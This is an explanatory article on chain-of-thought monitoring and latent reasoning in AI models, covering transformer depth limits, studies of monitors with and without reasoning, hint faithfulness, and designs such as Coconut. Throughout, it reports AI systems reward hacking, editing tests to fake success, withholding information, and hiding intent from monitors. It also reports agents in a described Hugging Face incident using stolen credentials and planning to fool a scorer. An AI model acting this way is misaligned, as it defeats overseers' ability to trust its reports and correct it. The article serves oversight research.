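# Latent reasoning in AI models and the loss of written evidence of intent

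## What is written reasoning, and why does it count as evidence of intent?

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that an AI language model carries out in its internal numbers, without writing it out as readable text. A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning that a model writes in words before it answers or acts. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and other developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, mainly because the writing improves results on hard problems. For safety work, developers can also read the text, or have a second model read it, to look for signs that the first model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes, describes this kind of monitoring as a real but fragile opportunity.

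Some newer designs would move part or all of the reasoning out of the text, which would reduce the safety benefit. The size of the reduction depends on why models write their reasoning down, which is a result of how they compute.

### Why a transformer has to write

Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into a row of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position in the row, using the vectors from the layer below at that position and earlier ones. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states. One run through the whole stack, called a forward pass, normally produces one new token. The model adds that token to the text and runs the stack again to get the next.

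Information in the model moves up through the layers and forward to later positions, but never back down. Suppose a model with 50 layers works out an intermediate result at layer 40. At later positions, only layers 41 to 50 can use that result, so at most ten more steps of work can build on it, however long the text becomes. If the model writes the result down as a token, however, the result enters again at the first layer and all 50 layers can build on it. This is why Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) explains that a written token can hold a partial sum, a loop counter or a flag, which the model then reads back and continues from.

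He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, developed this idea through proofs and experiments. They treat one forward pass as a circuit of fixed depth. A longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper, and only writing a token and reading it back adds depth. One of their test problems amounts to following a list of instructions for rearranging five objects and giving the net result. Each instruction is one of 60 permitted rearrangements. Anyone who notes the running result after each instruction can handle a list of any length. Small transformers that learned to take these notes solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased the notes before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models that never learned to take notes solved only short lists, though models with more layers could handle longer ones.

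The same group erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. These figures are harder to interpret than those for the toy problem, because nobody knows the best accuracy a single pass could reach on competition mathematics, and a model that normally works with its chain in view may also do worse simply because the chain is missing.

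Older theory also suggests that transformers need written steps to solve some problems. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) builds on results that a standard transformer that must answer at once cannot, in general, check whether two points in a network are connected. The main theorem of *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) is that a transformer with *T* written steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size *T* can solve.

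### The edited test

An actor has deceptive intent when it acts to make someone believe something false because that belief serves its aim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use nearly this definition for what they call strategic deception, which they distinguish from being wrong, hallucinating (stating invented facts) and saying known falsehoods without meaning to mislead. *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception more loosely, as systematically causing false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system has the goal of producing those beliefs. This definition avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have goals at all, but explaining what a model was trying to achieve still requires an account of its motive.

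In an invented example of the difficulty, a developer asks a coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files on its own, to fix a function that rounds invoice totals. One test expects the function to round 10.125 to 10.13, but it returns 10.12. After two failed attempts to fix the function, the agent changes the expected value in the test file to 10.12, reruns the tests and reports, "Rounding issue resolved, all tests pass."

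Some rounding rules round a final 5 to the nearest even digit, which gives 10.12, and the agent may have wrongly assumed that the company uses one. Or perhaps the project's guidelines tell contributors to update outdated expected values, and the agent misapplied this to a value that was correct. The agent may also have failed to repair the function and changed the number to make the developer think it had succeeded. The edited file and the final report look the same in every case.

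The text that the agent wrote before editing the test may show why it made the change. "Invoices here round half to even, so the test has the wrong value" points to an error. "The guidelines say to update expected values that no longer match" points to an instruction. "I can't fix this, but if I change the test they will think it works" points to a plan to hide the failure by making people believe the code works. Korbak and colleagues report similar contrasts from real transcripts. Some models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw, whereas another wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after reading a command that an attacker had planted on a web page.

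A remark such as "Let me just make the test pass" shows that the agent wanted a passing test, but not that it wanted the developer to hold a false belief. Under the audit rules in *TestJack* (2026), a system for checking the results of coding benchmarks, such remarks count only as supporting evidence. Under the grading rules in *FrogNano* (2026), a project that trains a small coding agent, an agent may change a test to fit behaviour that the task really asks for. A test that checks nothing may also be an honest mistake, and the grader's confidence must stay below 0.7 unless the agent also claims that the test validates its repair. Smith and colleagues raise another possibility, that models edit tests out of a reflex learned in training, without considering anyone's beliefs. A clear written statement of purpose would be evidence against that explanation, though the absence of one would not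 prove it.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine recent models coding tasks under ordinary instructions and again with added pressure, rewards, lax checking or conflicting goals. A judging model labelled between 1.6% and 22.2% of the ordinary runs deceptive, depending on the model, and between 10.7% and 68.1% of the runs with those additions. The label depends on a mismatch between the facts available to the agent and what it did or reported. Such a mismatch helps to rule out ignorance, but a trained reflex could also produce it. Investigators of real incidents therefore turn to the chain of thought. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought to judge why OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face and what they had tried to conceal.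 Most of the transcripts were sifted by AI tools that the investigators themselves considered unreliable.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect misbehaviour to show up in a model's written reasoning. First, some tasks take more steps than the model's layers can carry out on their own, so the model has to write down intermediate steps. If the most serious misbehaviour requires long planning, the model must write down part of that planning too. Second, models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to.

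Changing 10.13 to 10.12 takes so little reasoning that a capable model could decide on it within one forward pass. If the agent's text reveals its intent, that reflects the model's propensity to write out reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Keeping the wrong rounding consistent across invoices, logs and a later audit would require planning many steps that depend on one another, and a standard transformer would probably have to write some of them down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers some theoretical support for this, noting that under widely believed conjectures no shallow circuit can solve the general problem of planning under uncertainty.

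The way developers train reasoning models helps explain their propensity to reveal intent in the chain of thought. During reinforcement learning, when a model practises tasks and receives rewards, the reward typically depends on the final answer or action. The chain of thought gets no direct reward or penalty, so training changes it only insofar as the change helps the model reach a rewarded result. An agent would lose reward for admitting in its final report that it cheated, but not for admitting it in its reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain information that the model has learned to leave out of its output. This holds only as long as developers don't reward the reasoning for looking good, and Korbak and colleagues warn that even indirect pressure may affect it.

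Necessity also has gaps. It ensures that some working information passes through the text, but the model might keep the incriminating part in its hidden states or give words private meanings. The proofs by He and colleagues do not help here, since they hold whether or not anyone can read the chain. Korbak and colleagues address the worry about private meanings by arguing that models learn first from an enormous amount of human text and so tend to use words as people do. They concede that the incriminating part may stay hidden, and they leave open whether the most serious harms require hard reasoning. They also could not say how much of the success of monitoring so far came from necessity and how much from propensity.

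A change of architecture can remove a model's need to write out long serial reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a recurrent model, which feeds its internal results back through its own computation, can carry out such reasoning in its hidden states, so there is less reason to expect that it must think out loud. The change may remove only part of the need. In the framework of He and colleagues, a fixed number of extra runs through the layers raises the limit on how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing, but only a number of runs that grows with the problem removes that limit.

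A model's propensity to write out its reasoning depends on training, so a model with a recurrent design might keep writing candid reasoning out of habit. But Korbak and colleagues call this propensity "not generally robust". A model could lose the habit if it realises someone is monitoring its text, or if training pushes it to keep its reasoning short. And if the design replaces the written steps altogether, the model will have no written reasoning to monitor.

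### Faithfulness and monitorability

Written reasoning often omits or misstates what led a model to its answer. This seriously limits its value as evidence but does not make it worthless, and researchers distinguish its faithfulness from its monitorability. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a reasoning step faithful when it reflects the internal computation that produces the output, meaning that the model's hidden states encode the step's content and this encoding helps cause the output. They call a behaviour monitorable when an observer can detect it from the reasoning or the response more accurately than a simple baseline would, on cases not used to set up the observer. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability therefore depends partly on who is reading.

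In the rounding example, the agent might write only that the developer will not look at the test file. A reviewer would still learn most of what she needs from that sentence, even though it leaves out nearly all the computation in the model's layers. An agent might also fully explain its real reasons for the edit, but in a long argument about rounding conventions that the reviewer cannot follow.

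Faithfulness and monitorability are usually measured differently. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness by checking whether reading a model's reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question. It tests monitorability by introducing something that changes the model's answer, then checking whether a monitor that reads only the chain of thought can detect the influence.

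Li and colleagues looked for cases where there is evidence for one property but not the other. In their study of security flaws in code, suppressing an internal signal linked to a stated reasoning step changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random signals, which is some evidence that the step affected the verdict. But a jury of three language models, which was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer, graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, while giving every analysis the most common grade would have scored 53%. In a study of questions that came with a hint from a supposed authority, a monitor correctly identified the answers that had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis found no compact mechanism behind the change. The samples are small, and a rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor. The studies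 therefore support only the modest conclusion that a good score on one property doesn't remove the need to test the other.

### Three kinds of design

Three kinds of design allow a model to do more of its work without readable text. The first replaces words with vectors. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, the model skips the token and feeds its final hidden state directly back in as its next input, as a "continuous thought". The second, the looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token, so a result from a later layer can return to an earlier one without being written down. The third uses filler tokens. The model writes dots or other meaningless marks, which give it more positions to compute in but no more serial depth. The proofs by He and colleagues imply that such marks cannot replace a real chain of thought on tasks that need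 long serial calculation, although earlier experiments found that they can reproduce some of its gains.

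## How reliable is written reasoning as evidence of intent?

### Monitors with and without the reasoning

Most tests of written reasoning as evidence compare two monitors, usually language models. Researchers give one monitor only an agent's commands, edits and final report, and give the other the chain of thought as well. They run both on cases where they already know whether the agent misbehaved, and count how many instances of misbehavior each one detects.

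In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that was being trained on coding tasks with reinforcement learning and had learned two general ways to cheat. It could make the program exit early with a code that signals success, or raise an exception that made the test framework skip the tests. Either trick earned the reward without a working program, which researchers call reward hacking. A monitor using GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one being monitored, caught 60% of these hacks from the actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

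The reasoning was this informative partly because nobody had trained it to look innocent. The same team then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training reduced the cheating, but with more of it, the model went on cheating and stopped writing down that it meant to. The model is now outdated, so the 95% figure can't be applied to current ones, but the effect of the training is still a warning against penalising models for stating bad intent in their reasoning.

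Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, extended the comparison to many models and tasks in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). In some of their 24 test environments, they change the model's input and test whether a monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. In others, they test whether it can identify which method the model used or whether the output has a particular property. They score a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it flags by the share of harmless cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

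Monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors limited to actions, and longer chains were generally easier to monitor. Most of the models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time had not made them materially less so. That finding is now out of date, because OpenAI has since reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Davies and Bearman also note that OpenAI has published the comparison between monitors with its major releases since GPT-5.4 Thinking.

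Actions alone are a poor guide to intent, partly because final answers leave things out. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), small models received questions with a cue that favoured one answer. In several examples, running the layers more times made the final answer shorter, and its link to the cue was then explained only in the reasoning before it. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and do not claim that the models were hiding anything.

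Some findings about deception would be impossible without written reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measures covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. Extra training cut their rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. An output can show that information is missing, but somebody has to read the reasoning to judge whether the omission was deliberate. OpenAI acknowledged that its results depended on being able to read and trust that reasoning, and warned that models might have behaved better because they recognised the tests.

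### The Hugging Face agents

Wijk and colleagues applied this kind of reading to a real incident when they investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. The specified flaw cannot be exploited in an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs. About 700 agents, nearly all of them copies of an unreleased research model, ended up attacking Hugging Face together.

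The agents' actions alone look like an attempt to steal the answers, but their reasoning and their messages to one another pointed to a different motive. They had already worked out how to generate valid flags, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. They hoped that data from other runs, held at Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer so they could fool it. One agent considered planting a "sanitized fake trajectory" for it to find. This closely fits the definition of deceptive intent, except that the target was a program rather than a person.

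The text also showed that the agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought the group's research on cheating would be useful and because they were inclined to help their peers. One agent stayed out after reasoning that another agent's uploads were malicious.

In one respect, the recorded reasoning was more reliable than the recorded actions. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain faked tool calls, in which the command or output on record differs from what the machine did. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but could not rule out subtler fakes. Yet the agents showed no sign of trying to doctor their chains of thought, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. The investigators suspect that this came from training. OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned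 to write them without regard to who reads them. If so, the candour of this evidence depended on the same restraint in training that Baker and colleagues had recommended a year earlier.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, later wrote that not having these transcripts would have greatly hampered the inquiry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running, but this is a developer's estimate of its own tool after the event. The text was also not always easy to read. The investigators mark places where they could not tell what an agent's reasoning meant, and Davies and Bearman point to another OpenAI incident report that prints "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning.

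### Hints that models do not mention

The best-known evidence against written reasoning comes from much easier tasks. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints favoured. The models learned to follow the hints almost every time, but they often gave a false justification for the wrong answer and didn't mention the hint, as the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) recounts.

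Both models are now old, and the percentages depend heavily on how researchers build the test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had already found that reasoning models mention such cues far more often than models without that training. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the hint test on DeepSeek R1 and found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure. However, it used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the available version of the model may also have changed. Even in this test, about a quarter of the answers influenced by a hint did not acknowledge it.

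Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating a chain of thought as unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. A chain of thought compresses a great deal of computation into a few sentences, so it may omit the hint and still describe steps that helped produce the answer. As in earlier work, they found that three small open models didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the answers it had driven. When they replaced each of these chains of thought with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% in one, so many of the chains had some effect on the answer.

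Their most direct test separates two routes by which a hint can act. Let *p*(question, chain) be the probability that the model picks the hinted answer when it sees a given question followed by a given chain of thought. Then:

direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original chain) − *p*(plain question, original chain)

indirect effect = *p*(plain question, chain written under the hint) − *p*(plain question, original chain)

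To measure the indirect effect, the researchers hid the hint from the model and showed it only reasoning that it had written with the hint present but that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured some answer, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The remark had changed the model's written reasoning, and those changes affected its answer. When the hint was in the question's metadata and gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger, which is consistent with the model writing its reasoning to justify an answer it had already chosen.

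The study has weaknesses. The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint had only 36% precision and 31% recall, though the dots test gave similar results when the researchers kept only chains containing none of the hint's words. On Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that chains that didn't mention the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

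Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many reasoning chains for each question. With sixteen chains, one of the small models mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases, while the other two did so in fewer than half. Sampling more chains hardly helped the small models mention the other kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava interpreted the improvement as a sign that the single chains were incomplete rather than false.

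This is only partly reassuring for someone judging intent. A reviewer who reads an orderly argument for answer C learns some of the steps that led to C, but not the motive, which was deference to a professor. She also normally has one chain from one run, not the best of sixteen. It would help to know whether models mention a cue more often when it has more influence on the answer. Li and colleagues found no such link in 30 reasoning traces, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

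Hint tests also cover only one way that reasoning can mislead. Davies and Bearman describe chains that the model depends on for room to compute, although the words do not reflect the computation. Researchers can test for these by deleting or altering parts of the chain and checking whether performance drops as expected. A model's choice or order of words might also carry hidden content. If a paraphrase with the same apparent meaning lowers the model's score, the exact wording carried something that a reader could not see.

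### Why hacks show up and hints do not

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes an explanation for how a monitor can catch 95% of reward hacks when a model conceals most of the hints it uses. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it can settle on the answer first and write a rationalisation afterwards. Other misconduct requires the model to write down intermediate results. The team repeated earlier experiments but made the bad behaviour harder, so that models had to reason their way to it. The models then revealed that reasoning, and monitors could detect it.

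They also tried to get models to evade a monitor on purpose. The models could learn to obscure their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor. This is encouraging, but the tests used models from 2025, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control the form and content of its reasoning far better than its predecessors.

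*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring would require a model's chain of thought to contain the incriminating reasoning, in a form the monitor can read, whenever the model succeeds in a harmful action that needs reasoning. For harmful actions that don't need reasoning, a monitor can rely only on the model's propensity to write such reasoning down, and the hint studies measure how inconsistent that propensity can be.

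### When the reasoning persuades the monitor

Access to the reasoning can also make a monitor worse at catching violations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of simulated runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The monitor missed the violation in 19% of these runs when given only the actions, and in 51% when also given the full chain of thought.

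Exame traces the comparison to OpenAI's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, and describes the comparison's limits. The card does not give the number of runs or explain why the monitor did worse. The simulation touched no real systems. OpenAI had also temporarily asked AISI to process raw reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and less comparable. The monitor and the agent therefore came from the same model family, and AISI warns that related models may share blind spots.

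The reasoning made this monitor more lenient towards violations, cutting its catch rate from 81% to 49%, but the monitor may also have raised fewer false alarms. If it had wrongly flagged half of the harmless runs before and none afterwards, its score on the measure used by Guan and colleagues would have risen from about 0.41 to 0.49. The result therefore doesn't show that the monitor became worse overall at telling violations from harmless runs.

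A likely cause is that the monitor accepted the agent's excuses, though nobody has confirmed this. Davies and Bearman say that rationalised or biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent is not trying to. Similarly, Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to sift transcripts, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The first write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change.

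The agent in the rounding example could benefit in the same way. A monitor that sees only a changed test value has an obvious reason to flag it. If the monitor also reads a fluent paragraph about rounding half to even, it may let the change pass, whether or not the paragraph gives the agent's real reason. One possible safeguard is to judge the actions first without the reasoning, then let the reasoning add suspicion but never remove it. This would cause more false alarms, because an honest explanation could no longer clear a harmless action that looked suspicious.

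OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, as quoted in the thezvi newsletter's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The two new models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, omissions that a reviewer would want the reasoning to explain. The newsletter predicts that this monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters. It also accepts that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts, which the quoted results support better than they support the prediction.

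### Who can read the raw text

Few people outside the companies can carry out these checks on the leading models. OpenAI has shown users summaries instead of the raw reasoning since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and Google and Anthropic adopted summaries in 2025. A summary may omit a remark that reveals a motive. Companies have reason to withhold the raw text because competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Anyone who runs an open model such as DeepSeek R1 can read all of its written reasoning, which makes open models convenient for academic work, but it is unclear how well findings from them apply to the leading models.

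Developers let selected outsiders see more of their models' reasoning. They shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026. Google DeepMind says it may grant such access when this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective. For the Hugging Face inquiry, two METR employees and Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days. Their private report to the company contained over 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so that version paraphrases some of the others. The investigators also could not question the main model involved. Readers of the public version have to trust most of the investigators' judgements about motive because they cannot check them against the transcripts.

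Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified third parties the raw traces and the relevant details of the model's architecture. The architectural details matter because the presence of a chain of thought does not prove that the model needed it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, counts chain-of-thought monitorability among twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use. A second rater checked seven of the twenty for technical readiness and judged two of them, including chain-of-thought monitorability, less ready than Ansari had.

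### Which intentions the text reveals

Written reasoning is best at showing what an agent knew. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in AISI's simulated cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra often recognised the scope of its task in its reasoning and went beyond it anyway. An observer who saw only the commands could not have ruled out that the model was unaware of the scope. The reasoning still leaves some doubt about whether the model was deliberately defying the rules. The behaviour fell substantially when AISI stated that anything not listed was out of scope, so in some runs the model may have been reading the rules loosely.

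Long or shared plans are also likely to leave traces, as the Hugging Face agents' plans did. A model's suspicion that it is being tested is likely to leave traces too, and this matters for intent because an agent may behave well only while it thinks it is being tested. In an OpenAI study from November 2026, six models wrote down this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real coding work. The figures include only suspicions the models wrote down, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

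Written reasoning is much weaker evidence about motives that can act without intermediate steps, such as deference to an authority or a quick decision to take a shortcut. For these motives, a chain of thought with no admission proves little. Suppose one run in ten is deceptive and honest runs never contain an admission. If 95% of deceptive runs contain an admission, a chain without one lowers the probability of deception from 10% to about 0.6%. If only 25% do, it lowers the probability to about 7.7%. These results are only illustrative, because the two rates come from the reward-hacking and hint studies, which measured different things. The coding agent's edit to the rounding test is probably closer to the hint case.

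## How can a model reason in vectors instead of words?

When a language model writes a token of its reasoning, only that token goes back into the first layer, not the hidden state that produced it, which is often several thousand numbers long. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) calls this a limit on the model's "expressive bandwidth". Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, add that most tokens in a chain of thought only keep the text grammatical and coherent. Sending back the hidden state instead of the token would avoid both problems, but it would also remove text that a reviewer could have read.

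### Coconut

The best-known design of this kind is Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta introduced it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (December 2024). A Coconut model switches between two modes. In language mode, it works like any other language model. In latent mode, it takes its own last hidden state, called a continuous thought, as its next input.

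Let *E*ₜ be the list of input vectors up to position *t*, and *h*ₜ the top layer's hidden state at that position. Let *e*(*x*) be the embedding of token *x*, which is the vector the model looks up for it. The matrix *W* turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. An ordinary step is then:

*h*ₜ = Transformer(*E*ₜ); choose *x*ₜ₊₁ using softmax(*W h*ₜ); *E*ₜ₊₁ = [*E*ₜ, *e*(*x*ₜ₊₁)]

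A latent step is shorter:

*h*ₜ = Transformer(*E*ₜ); *E*ₜ₊₁ = [*E*ₜ, *h*ₜ]

A marker after the question starts latent mode, and another marker ends it. The researchers tried training a small classifier to decide when to end it, but using a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, so they mostly used a fixed number.

An ordinary pretrained model has never received hidden states as input, so Hao and colleagues train it in stages to use them. Suppose a shop buys 5 crates of 12 bottles and breaks 7. The training solution has two written steps, "12 × 5 = 60" and "60 − 7 = 53", followed by the answer. At first the model learns to write both steps. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model writes the second step and the answer. Later, four thoughts replace both steps, and the model writes only the answer. The team used two thoughts per written step for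 mathematics and one for logic puzzles.

The researchers mask the training loss, which measures the model's error, on the question and the thoughts, so it covers only the text that follows. Training therefore doesn't require a thought to encode a step such as "12 × 5 = 60", only to make the remaining text easier to predict. Hao and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model may find a better representation than human language. It also means that the thoughts a reviewer examines may not correspond to any sentence.

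Training improves the thoughts using gradients, which measure how the error in the later text would change if each number changed slightly. Gradients cannot pass back through the choice of a token, because that choice is all-or-nothing. A continuous thought involves no such choice, so gradients can pass from an error in the answer back through the whole series of thoughts, and training can adjust the weights that produced them. Training is slower, though, because each thought depends on the one before, so an example with *n* thoughts takes *n* + 1 forward passes.

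### Where Coconut won and lost

Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using three sets of problems. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems. In ProntoQA and ProsQA, the model must link statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus". The team built ProsQA with more dead ends than ProntoQA, so that solving it takes more planning.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
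|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, pause tokens in place of thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing in place of thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

On mathematics (GSM8K), Coconut scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning, though it used about 8 positions per problem, counting the thoughts, compared with 25 for the written chain. On ProsQA it scored almost twenty points higher. But the model with pause tokens did about as well on ProsQA, even though a pause token is the same every time and so sends no result from the top layer back to the bottom. Even the model with nothing in place of the removed steps reached 95.5%. Most of the gain on ProsQA therefore seems to come from the staged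 training. Hao and colleagues suggest that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the two logic tasks. The vectors did matter on GSM8K, where Coconut scored ten points higher than the model with pause tokens.

The paper claims that one continuous thought can hold several branches of a search. A simple sum shows how this is possible. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be vectors of length 1 that stand for three possible next steps and are nearly at right angles to one another, which is easy to arrange in thousands of dimensions. The vector *v* = 0.5*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c* then keeps all three options, whereas a written step would have to name one. A later layer can recover the weight of the first option by computing *v* · *a* ≈ 0.5.

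To look for this in Coconut, Hao and colleagues ended latent mode early and checked which concept the model would write next. In one ProsQA problem, four concepts could follow the starting point. After one thought, the most probable concept was "lempus", at only 0.33. After two thoughts, it was "rorpus", which lies on a different branch, at 0.87. Across the test set, the model's probabilities were more spread out after the first thought than after the second. The researchers interpret this as breadth-first search, in which a solver extends every open path one step at a time and gradually drops the bad ones.

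The evidence does not fully support the claim. An ordinary model also spreads its probability over several next words before it picks one, so a spread does not show that the next latent step worked on each option. The pause-token model's score also shows that ProsQA can be solved without any search in the fed-back vectors. Hao and colleagues cite later theoretical work showing that continuous thoughts can encode several paths at once, but this does not establish that a trained model relies on that ability. If models do rely on it, there may be no decision for reviewers to find before the agent acts. In the rounding example, a written chain usually commits the agent to repairing the function or editing the test, whereas a vector could keep both options open until the agent acts.

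### How much a vector can carry

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, base the bandwidth argument on the fact that a choice among *V* tokens carries at most log₂ *V* bits, or about 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 65,536 bits. A model would have to write almost 4,000 tokens to match the capacity of one such vector.

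But this figure measures storage capacity, and a model may use very little of it. Coconut makes no random choices in latent mode, so the same model given the same question always computes the same thoughts, apart from rounding errors. The vector therefore holds only what the model has worked out from the question and its weights, which saves the model from working it out again.

Much of a hidden state's capacity is also too unreliable to store information. When Wang and colleagues fed recorded hidden states back into their model, the stored values still changed by about 1% because the model processed the tokens all at once instead of one by one. They also add a little random noise to each state during training, which discourages the model from relying on tiny differences. Later layers may ignore most of the information that remains. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and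 colleagues, 2026) cites several analyses in which continuous thoughts became overly similar to one another and had little effect on the answer.

Their own method suggests how few bits can be enough. It replaces written reasoning with tokens from an invented vocabulary of 10,000, each of which carries at most 13.3 bits. A model with 4 billion parameters used an average of 6.5 of these tokens per problem, or about 86 bits, and solved 62.2% of a set of GSM8K problems. The same model solved 27.4% when it answered directly. (Later positions can still read some of the hidden states behind the tokens, so the 86 bits are not the model's whole working memory.)

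Bandwidth is a poor measure of the risk to oversight, because the choice between an honest report and a deceptive one takes only a single bit. A model could carry that bit in a continuous thought, an invented token or an odd choice of word, and a reviewer's chance of noticing it depends on whether she can read the form it takes.

### What other designs leave for a reader

CODI, a method from 2025, feeds vectors back as Coconut does but trains the model differently. Chang and colleagues describe its training as self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own behaviour in another mode. The same model solves each training problem once with a written chain and once with continuous thoughts. Training then pulls the hidden state just before the answer in the continuous-thought solution towards the corresponding state in the written one. This gives the vectors a target without removing the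 written steps in stages. The written chain exists only during training, so in use a reader sees only the question and the answer, as with a fully latent Coconut model.

*Soft Thinking* (2025) stays closer to words. At each step it takes the model's probabilities for the next token and feeds back a weighted mixture of the tokens' embeddings:

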